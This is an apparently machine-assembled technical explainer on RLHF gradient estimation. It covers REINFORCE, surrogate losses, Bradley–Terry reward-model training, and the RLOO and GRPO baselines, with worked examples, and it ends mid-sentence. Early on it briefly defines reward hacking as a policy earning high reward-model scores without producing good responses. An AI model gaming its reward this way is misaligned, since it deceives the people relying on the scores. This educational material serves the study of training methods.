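# How gradients are estimated when reward models and policies are trained on human preferences

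## Why a human preference gives no gradient by itself

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone or helpfulness. A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another, the response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Each such judgment is a preference, and training has to turn many thousands of them into changes in the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behavior.

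Neural networks learn almost entirely by following gradients. The gradient of a quantity lists, for each weight, the rate at which the quantity would rise if that weight grew slightly. An optimizer moves all the weights a small step in the direction of the gradient, computes a new gradient, and repeats. A human preference doesn't come with a gradient, so researchers have to estimate one, and their methods differ considerably in how much computation they need, how noisy their estimates are, and how they fail.

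### The pipeline in outline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the best-known recipe, which has three steps, to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, with a team of 40 contractors. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would probably prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of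 the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y|x)$: the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under weights $\theta$. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, a policy can find responses that score well without being any good, a failure known as reward hacking. Trainers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The objective is

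$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy samples, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie), and $\beta$ sets the price. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had this form, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still presents it as the core of the method. The penalty brings gradient problems of its own; the difficulties below arise even with $\beta = 0$.

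RLHF is now one of several stages in post-training a language model. Another stage uses verifiable rewards, which come from a check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct, and don't involve a model of human preferences. Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies the book that both stages use the same policy-gradient algorithms. So much of the recent evidence about these algorithms comes from mathematics and code, and those results may not hold when the reward is a learned, fallible estimate of what people like.

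### Where backpropagation stops

Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, organized so that a computer can apply it to a very long calculation. Suppose a weight $w$ multiplies an input of 3 to give $h = 3w$, and the loss (the quantity to reduce) is $L = (h-5)^2$. When $w = 1$, $h$ is 3. The loss changes with $h$ at rate $2(h-5) = -4$, and $h$ changes with $w$ at rate 3, so the loss changes with $w$ at rate $-12$, and a small increase in $w$ lowers the loss. In a large network, backpropagation starts from the loss and multiplies rates backward through the layers until every weight has its entry in the gradient.

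Backpropagation is enough to compute a gradient only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015, *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*). In RLHF, the weights determine token probabilities, the model samples tokens from those probabilities, and a person judges the finished response. The sampling and the judgment have no usable derivative, and the judgment also carries little information.

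A labeler who reads two answers and picks the second supplies one bit of information. She can't report how much her preference would have changed if the word "probably" had been very slightly more like "certainly", so her judgment can't be differentiated. A reward model partly solves this problem. It is a neural network fitted to the preferences with a loss on pairs of responses, so it has derivatives with respect to its own weights and the vectors that represent the tokens it reads. If the policy's output were a smooth function of its weights, backpropagation could continue from those vectors to the policy's weights.

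The reward is not a differentiable function of the policy's weights, because the response is sampled. Suppose the policy gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.50. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and emits "yes" if the number is below 0.50. If it draws 0.37, it emits "yes". If a small change to the weights raises the probability to 0.51, the same draw gives the same token, the same response and the same reward. The derivative of the reward is therefore zero, and it stays zero until the probability crosses 0.37, where the token flips and the derivative does not exist. Backpropagation through this step gives no useful gradient. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, made the same point about units with two possible outputs, noting that the derivative of performance with respect to the output need not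 have any particular relationship to the derivative with respect to the probability.

The remaining obstacle is a lack of information rather than a problem with the calculus. A response may run to hundreds of tokens, but the reward model usually gives one number for all of them, which provides very little information about which tokens earned the score. An otherwise excellent page with one false sentence gets a mediocre score, and the sentence can't be identified from that score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the score arrives at the final token and only the KL penalty has a separate value for each token.

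### The score-function estimator

The way past the sampling problem is to stop differentiating individual outcomes and differentiate their average. A single reward jumps or stays put as the weights move, but the expected reward changes smoothly, since the probabilities do. For a fixed prompt $x$,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(y).$$

The sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ responses of length 20 alone, so nobody can compute it, and any practical method has to work from samples. Differentiating term by term gives

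$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

The reward appears here only as a number. Its derivative has dropped out, because $r$ depends on the response and not on the policy's weights. But this is not yet something one can sample. Lambert's lecture points out that $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution (its values sum to zero, so some of them are negative), and one cannot draw responses from it. The repair is an identity about logarithms: since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting,

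$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \,\big].$$

Each term is now weighted by the policy's probability of generating that response, so the sum is an average over responses that the policy generates. We can estimate this average by sampling $N$ responses, scoring each one, multiplying each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and taking the mean. Backpropagation can compute the log-probability gradient because the log-probability of a fixed response is a differentiable function of the weights.

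Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ the score function, so the estimator is called the score-function estimator. This "score" is unrelated to the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, the same estimator is called the "policy gradient" or REINFORCE, which is Williams's name for it. The estimator is older than both names, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) traces it to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing nuclear reactors.

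For a language model the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one sample contributes

$$r(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The thin signal is visible in the formula: the same $r(y)$ multiplies every token, the false sentence and the excellent ones alike. Over many samples this sorts itself out, since tokens that tend to appear in good responses gain on balance. It can take a great many samples. Williams found the version with one reward at the end of an episode "especially slow", and put this down to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over everything that came before.

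For this estimator, the reward can be a black box, discontinuous or discrete, as long as someone can evaluate it, as Mohamed and colleagues stress. A person's thumbs-up is enough. The probabilities, however, must be differentiable in the weights, and the set of possible outcomes must not change with the weights. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. Its average is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $+1/2$, but the estimator returns $-1/2$. Language models avoid this error as long as the sampler draws from the full distribution, because their softmax function gives every token a positive probability.

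### Two responses, worked through

Suppose a policy has a single weight $\theta$ and chooses between two responses, A and B. It picks A with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and B otherwise. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. At $\theta \approx -2.2$, $p = 0.1$.

In this example, the true gradient can be computed exactly. The expected reward is $p = \sigma(\theta)$, and its derivative is $p(1-p) = 0.09$. The gradient can also be estimated from one sample by multiplying the reward by the derivative of the sample's log-probability. That derivative is $1-p = 0.9$ for A and $-p = -0.1$ for B, so drawing A gives an estimate of $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$ and drawing B gives $0 \times (-0.1) = 0$. The average over draws is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, which matches the true gradient, but a single estimate is zero nine times in ten and ten times too large once in ten.

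The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average and the true gradient, and here it is zero. The variance is the mean squared deviation of single estimates from their average, which here is $0.1 \times 0.9^2 - 0.09^2 = 0.0729$. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.27, three times the true gradient. Averaging $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$, so reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the true gradient would take 900 samples. In this example the ratio of standard deviation to gradient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as successes become rarer, from 3 at $p = 0.1$ to about 10 at $p = 0.01$.

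Mohamed and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate helps guarantee that the optimization converges, and that low variance makes training faster by permitting larger steps. Several popular methods have some bias but much less variance, which can be worthwhile.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the true gradient unchanged but can greatly increase the variance of its estimate. If both rewards in the example rise by 100, so that A earns 101 and B earns 100, the true gradient is still 0.09. But a draw of A now gives $101 \times 0.9 = 90.9$, a draw of B gives $100 \times (-0.1) = -10$, and the variance is about 916. Nine steps in ten push the policy *away* from the better response, and a rare large step has to make up for them. This matters in practice because preferences only establish which response is better, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. *Fine-Tuning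 Language Models from Human Preferences* rescaled its reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. Subtracting a baseline from the reward is the more general remedy.

A run can go wrong in this way even when its gradient estimates are unbiased. Williams discusses a simple two-action algorithm of the same family whose expected step always points toward the better action, but that still has a nonzero chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

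### Surrogate losses

Software for automatic differentiation expects a loss, a single number to differentiate. The score-function estimator is already a gradient, so programmers work backward and write down a function whose derivative is the estimator. Such a function is a surrogate loss. In one line of pseudocode:

```
loss = -mean(stop_gradient(reward) * log_prob(response))
```

The minus sign is there because optimizers minimize. `log_prob` adds up the token log-probabilities, and `stop_gradient` (`detach` in PyTorch) returns its argument unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant during differentiation. This makes no difference if the reward is a plain number. But if the multiplier is computed from the policy's weights, then without `stop_gradient` the software would add a term that the estimator does not contain, the log-probability times the derivative of the reward.

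With a draw of A in the two-response example, this loss is $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ and its derivative is $-0.9$, so a gradient descent step correctly raises $\theta$. The value of the loss, however, doesn't measure how well the policy performs. As the policy improves, the average loss on fresh samples, $-p \log p$, goes from 0.23 at $p = 0.1$ up to 0.35 at $p = 0.5$ and then down to 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, while the expected reward rises steadily. Someone watching only the loss curve would wrongly conclude that training was failing in the first half.

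OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its introductory course on deep reinforcement learning, states that "The loss function means nothing." The loss has the correct gradient only at the current weights and on data that those weights produced. After one step, the loss no longer tracks performance, and an optimizer that keeps minimizing it on the same batch can drive it down while performance collapses. For example, a response with a reward of $-1$ contributes its log-probability to the loss. This contribution falls without limit as the response's probability approaches zero, regardless of what the policy will write instead.

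*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) builds a surrogate whose value is also meaningful. It multiplies the reward by $\exp(\log \pi - \text{stop\_gradient}(\log \pi))$. The exponent is zero, so the factor equals 1 and the expression evaluates to the reward, while its derivative is still $r\,\nabla \log \pi$. For a draw of A, the loss is $-1$ in this form and 2.3 in the logarithmic form, and the derivative is $-0.9$ in both. Foerster and colleagues designed the method to get second derivatives right. On a toy problem whose true second derivative is $-4$, repeating the ordinary surrogate construction gives $-2$. Ordinary RLHF training uses only first derivatives, so it avoids this error.

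### Two other routes to a gradient

The score-function estimator uses only the reward's value, whereas a pathwise gradient is computed by backpropagating from the reward through the generated output into the policy's weights. This requires the randomness to come from a source that doesn't depend on those weights. In Williams's example, a number $y$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is written as $y = \mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise, so $y$ is a smooth function of $\mu$ with derivative 1. Pathwise estimates usually have lower variance. If the reward is $y^2$ and $\mu = \sigma = 1$, the true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is 2, and the one-sample pathwise estimate has variance 4, compared with 30 for the score-function estimate. But Schulman and colleagues warn that pathwise gradients become noisy too when the reward is a rough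 function of the output. The method also can't be applied directly to text, because no smooth function turns noise into a discrete token. The token has to be replaced with a continuous blend, as in the Gumbel-softmax method.

A zeroth-order method does not use backpropagation. It perturbs the weights, measures the reward, and estimates the slope from the difference, as evolution strategies do with many random perturbations. In the two-response example, shifting $\theta$ up and down by 0.1 gives expected rewards of 0.1094 and 0.0914. Their difference divided by 0.2 is 0.0901, which is slightly biased because the step is finite. Sampling adds much more error. With one response sampled at each setting, the two rewards are equal 82 percent of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and otherwise the estimate is $+5$ or $-5$. The variance is about 4.5, roughly sixty times that of the score-function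 estimate, even with only one weight to perturb. However, the method only needs to run the model and read off a reward, so it saves the memory that backpropagation uses to store intermediate results.

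## Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons

A policy in training produces far more responses than people could judge, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons and use the reward model's scores for the remaining responses. Standard reward models return only a number, but some newer ones write a verdict.

The standard reward model has the easiest gradient to estimate in RLHF. The prompts, responses and labels all exist before training starts, so the loss on a batch of comparisons is a deterministic, differentiable function of the reward model's weights $\phi$, and backpropagation computes its gradient exactly. Training doesn't require sampling responses, so it avoids the noise of the score-function estimator. The gradient still varies from batch to batch, as in any supervised learning, and some labels are wrong.

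### From short clips to ranked answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. A person watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers trained a neural network to assign a reward to every step so that the clip people picked tended to have the higher total. Meanwhile, a policy-gradient algorithm trained the agent on the predicted rewards.

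Training the reward model took surprisingly few comparisons. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons, each taking three to five seconds, worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents did well on several games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. People gave feedback on under 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

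The comparisons had to be collected throughout training, though. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the beginning, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley over and over. The reward model had not been trained on comparisons that included this behavior, so its scores for it were unreliable.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a language model with 6 billion weights, replacing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs the score. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into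 the same update prevented this overfitting and reduced computation, since the network then processed each response only once.

These reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices of labelers whose judgments were in the training data, and 69.6 percent of the choices of other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time, which limits how accurate a reward model can be. If their choices are independent, a model that always predicted the majority choice would match a single labeler only 73 to 84 percent of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

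### The Bradley–Terry loss

Both projects used a statistical model of comparisons called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength $s$, and item A beats item B with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, where the score $r$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

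Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, let $\Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$ be the score difference. The loss is the negative log-probability of the choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

Since the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, and the chain rule gives

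$$\nabla_\phi L = -\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big].$$

A gradient descent step raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, with a weight of $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. This weight is the probability the reward model currently assigns to the other response being preferred. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.119 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 0.881 when it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss to the policy's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model.

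### Where the scores settle

Suppose that 70 percent of judges prefer A to B. With $\Delta = r_A - r_B$, the average loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.7$. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, which means $\Delta = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The size of the gap therefore has a meaning: it is the logarithm of the odds that a judge picks A.

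A reward gap of 0.85 can arise from different patterns of preference. Everyone may find A very slightly better and choose a little carelessly, or 70 percent may love A while 30 percent strongly dislike it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap. They add that developers commonly reduce split votes to one majority label, which discards even that information.

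When all the labels for a pair agree, the derivative of the loss is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is negative at every finite gap, so training keeps increasing $\Delta$. The weight $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ shrinks to 0.0067 at $\Delta = 5$ but never reaches zero. The same is true of a pair with only one label. Regularization, stopping training, and the need to fit similar pairs with the opposite label all limit the gap. Christiano and colleagues penalized large network weights and tuned the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons at 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

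The zero point of the scores is arbitrary because the loss depends only on differences. Add any number $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$, and the difference becomes

$$[r_A + c(x)] - [r_B + c(x)] = r_A - r_B.$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss or its gradient. Scores of 3 and 1 fit a comparison as well as 103 and 101. The constant can be different for every prompt, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another isn't evidence that the first response is better. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. They used the same shift for all prompts, which sets the general level of the scores but doesn't change the differences between prompts.

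Scores also cannot reproduce cyclic preferences. Suppose one judge ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A would each have to be $\ln 2$, but they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split for each pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, count such cycles among the model's basic limitations.

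### Similar responses get weak updates

In the gradient, the weight $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ multiplies the bracket, which is the difference between the gradients of the two scores and can be very small. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bracket's size depends largely on how differently the network represents the two responses.

In a standard reward model the language model turns the prompt and response into a vector $h$, and a final linear layer computes the score $w \cdot h + b$. The derivative of the score difference with respect to $w$ is $h_w - h_l$, the difference between the two vectors. For this layer, then, the length of the gradient (its norm) is exactly

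$$\|\nabla_w L\| = (1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\|h_w - h_l\|.$$

For the layers below there is only an upper bound, which holds if the network's derivatives change smoothly with its representations. Combining the two gives

$$\|\nabla_\phi L\| \le (1-\sigma(\Delta))\, k\, \|h_w - h_l\|,$$

where $k$ depends on the network's smoothness and the length of $w$. The update is thus a product of prediction error and representation distance.

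Suppose the model misranks two pairs equally, both at $\Delta = -2$, with distances of 10 and 1 between their responses. Their gradients in the final layer have norms of 8.81 and 0.881. A third pair, also with a distance of 10, is already ranked correctly at $\Delta = 2$. Its gradient has a norm of 1.19, so it moves the final layer more than the misranked pair of similar responses does.

Details often matter in pairs of similar responses. In one example from Xie and colleagues, two Go functions that are supposed to find the largest prime factor of a number differ in a single letter. One checks whether the candidate factor `j` is prime, and the other checks `n`, the original number. Since the task guarantees that `n` isn't prime, the second function always returns 1. A refusal and a harmful answer, by contrast, lie far apart, so the network gets a strong signal from them. On RewardBench, a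 benchmark of response pairs, the reasoning category had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concluded that similar pairs are common when pairs are drawn at random from the responses to one prompt, so they are probably common in ordinary preference data too.

The correction, which Xie and colleagues call NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

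$$\frac{\mu}{\|h_w - h_l\| + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A stop-gradient keeps the software from differentiating the factor itself. If $\mu$ is 5.5, both misranked pairs in the example now have a final-layer gradient of about 4.8. The distances are available from the ordinary forward pass, so the correction costs almost nothing. Dividing by the norm of the whole bracket would be more exact, but it would take extra backward passes. In a 2-billion-weight Gemma model the distance tracked that norm closely, with a correlation of 0.93. In a 3-billion-weight Llama model the correlation was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training.

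The researchers trained both models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs that the reward models ranked correctly.

| Model and training data | Reasoning: standard loss | Reasoning: NormBT | Average: standard loss | Average: NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
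| Gemma, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The overall gains are between one and two points and come mostly from reasoning. A repeat with five random seeds and half the data gave similar results, with gains of 5.2 points on reasoning and 1.5 on average, and no clear change in safety. On the harder *RewardBench 2* (2025), where most questions have one correct response out of four, the average rose from 30.1 to 34.2 percent. Guessing gets 25 percent on those questions, so both models were weak.

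Results of this kind need to be tested on an actual policy, but Xie and colleagues didn't train one with reinforcement learning. Their closest test was best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks one response from up to 402 samples. A larger reward model gave higher scores to the responses picked by a model trained with NormBT than to those picked by a model trained with the standard loss. Xie and colleagues also warn that two responses can be close together because they are near-duplicates, in which case the label is little better than random and the correction amplifies the noise. Their datasets contained few such pairs.

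### Ties and wrong labels

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Christiano and colleagues recorded one as half a vote for each clip, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5$, which draws the gap toward zero. Without ties in the training data, nothing directly draws the gap toward zero. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models produced similar score gaps whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair, even after training on every annotator's label. *RewardBench 2* tests for a related fault by checking, on prompts with several correct answers, whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The two models that scored 30.1 and 34.2 overall scored 11.2 and 14.8 on this test.

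Wrong labels distort the gradient most where the reward model is confident and correct. If the true gap is 6 and a labeler clicks the wrong button, the loss is computed at $\Delta = -6$, where the weight is 0.998, nearly the maximum. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so the probability of a choice becomes $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)$. The weight on the same mistake then falls to 0.04, while an ordinary misranking at $\Delta = -2$ still has a weight of 0.60.

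The share of wrong labels is hard to establish. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error detector on five public datasets and flagged between 1.4 and 47.8 percent of the samples. The high figures are probably overestimates, because the detector examines each response separately and can mistake a good answer that lost to a better one for a labeling error. Purely random errors also do less harm than their number suggests, because they average out. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise flipped 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, though it seemed to need more comparisons to emerge clearly.

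Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, address both problems by using labels with more than two values. Their annotators' labels run from $-3$ (significantly worse) to $+3$ (significantly better), with 0 for a tie. The method divides the range of possible gaps $\Delta$ into seven intervals, one for each label, and learns the boundaries together with the reward model. The probability of a label is the difference between two sigmoid functions. If the boundaries of "slightly better" lie at 0.5 and 1.5, for instance, its probability is

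$$\sigma(1.5-\Delta) - \sigma(0.5-\Delta).$$

This is largest at $\Delta = 1$, the middle of the interval, so a mild preference now has a finite target. With symmetric boundaries, a tie has a target of zero. Only the two extreme labels still have no finite target. The boundaries could also grow without limit along with the scores, so the researchers penalize large boundaries.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method cut misranked RewardBench pairs from 433 to 282, compared with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The average score gap on the remaining errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5, though some of that drop may reflect a smaller scale of scores, since the penalty restrains them. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random left performance about the same. The method's advantage was less consistent over simpler ways of using graded labels, such as requiring a larger score gap for a stronger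 preference. The symmetric version had the best RewardBench average in three of six combinations of model and dataset. Smaller gaps are also not always better for the policy, because it learns slowly from responses with nearly equal scores.

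## Comparing sampled responses with each other (RLOO and GRPO)

The score-function estimator can turn a reward model's scores into a gradient for the policy, but the estimate is noisy, especially when the scores have an arbitrary zero point. To reduce the noise, the trainer usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, typically an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for responses that scored above the baseline and negative for those that scored below it.

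Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the remaining reward from a partial response. The critic is often about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. RLOO and GRPO don't need a critic because they sample a group of responses to the same prompt and compare them with each other.

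### Why a baseline adds no bias

With a baseline $b$, each sample contributes $(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ to the gradient estimate. The subtracted part averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The proof takes $b$ outside the sum, so $b$ must not depend on the sampled response. It may depend on the prompt, on earlier training, or on other responses that the policy sampled independently. A baseline equal to the response's own reward would violate this condition and make every advantage zero.

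In the earlier two-response example, the policy picks A (reward 1) with probability 0.1 and B (reward 0) otherwise, and the true gradient is 0.09. With the mean reward of 0.1 as the baseline, drawing A gives a gradient estimate of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and drawing B gives $(-0.1)\times(-0.1) = 0.01$. The average estimate is still 0.09, and the variance falls from 0.0729 to 0.0576. If both rewards rise by 100, the mean rises with them and the variance stays at 0.0576. Without the baseline, it would grow to about 916.

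The mean is not always the best choice, though. With a baseline of 0.9, drawing A gives $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ and drawing B gives $(-0.9)\times(-0.1) = 0.09$. Every sample returns the true gradient, and the variance is zero. In general, the baseline with the lowest variance is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\,\big]},$$

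an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with longer log-probability gradients. The gradient for A is nine times as long as the gradient for B, so A's reward counts 81 times as much per draw. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, note that these lengths are expensive to compute for a language model, and that the mean reward is a heuristic that trainers use because it is easy to estimate.

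### RLOO

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the other responses in the group to estimate the mean. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

The baseline leaves out the response's own reward, so the estimate has no bias. If one response in four succeeds, its advantage is $1 - 0 = 1$, and the advantage of each failure is $0 - 1/3 = -1/3$.

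A baseline computed from a few samples is noisy. In the two-response example, the group's averaged gradient estimate has the following variance.

| Responses in the group | No baseline | Leave-one-out mean | Exact mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0365 | 0.0369 | 0.0288 |
| 4 | 0.0182 | 0.0158 | 0.0144 |
| 8 | 0.0091 | 0.0075 | 0.0072 |

With two responses, the leave-one-out baseline gives slightly higher variance than no baseline, and with eight it is nearly as good as the exact mean. The estimator without a baseline looks better here because these rewards start at zero. If both rewards rise by 100, that estimator's variance for a group of eight is about 115, and the other two columns don't change.

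In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) took RLOO from earlier work by Kool and colleagues and tested it on preference rewards. They argued that PPO was designed for policies that start nearly random, whereas a pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so noisy gradients are less dangerous. They trained Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to hold helpful and harmless conversations (HH). GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference responses, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

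| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Comparing responses within a group doesn't explain all of RLOO's lead over PPO, because REINFORCE also beat PPO with a single response per prompt and a running average of past rewards as its baseline. The PPO runs may also have been a weak comparison, since on HH with Llama the PPO-trained model averaged only 16.5 tokens per response, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. The models were small by 2026 standards, and Ahmadian and colleagues didn't check GPT-4's judgments against those of humans or study reward hacking. The experiment still showed that a much simpler estimator could compete with PPO on preference rewards.

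### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) appeared in the same month, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response's own reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage. GRPO then divides each response's total token loss by the response's length and uses PPO's clipping to limit large updates. In the original experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model generated 64 answers to each mathematics question, and a learned reward model scored them. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

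*DeepSeekMath* also argues that groups suit preference-based rewards because reward models, too, are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the group mean cancels the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ in the reward model's scores.

Including a response's own reward in the baseline violates the independence condition, but the damage turns out to be harmless. Separating $r_i$ from the rest of the mean gives

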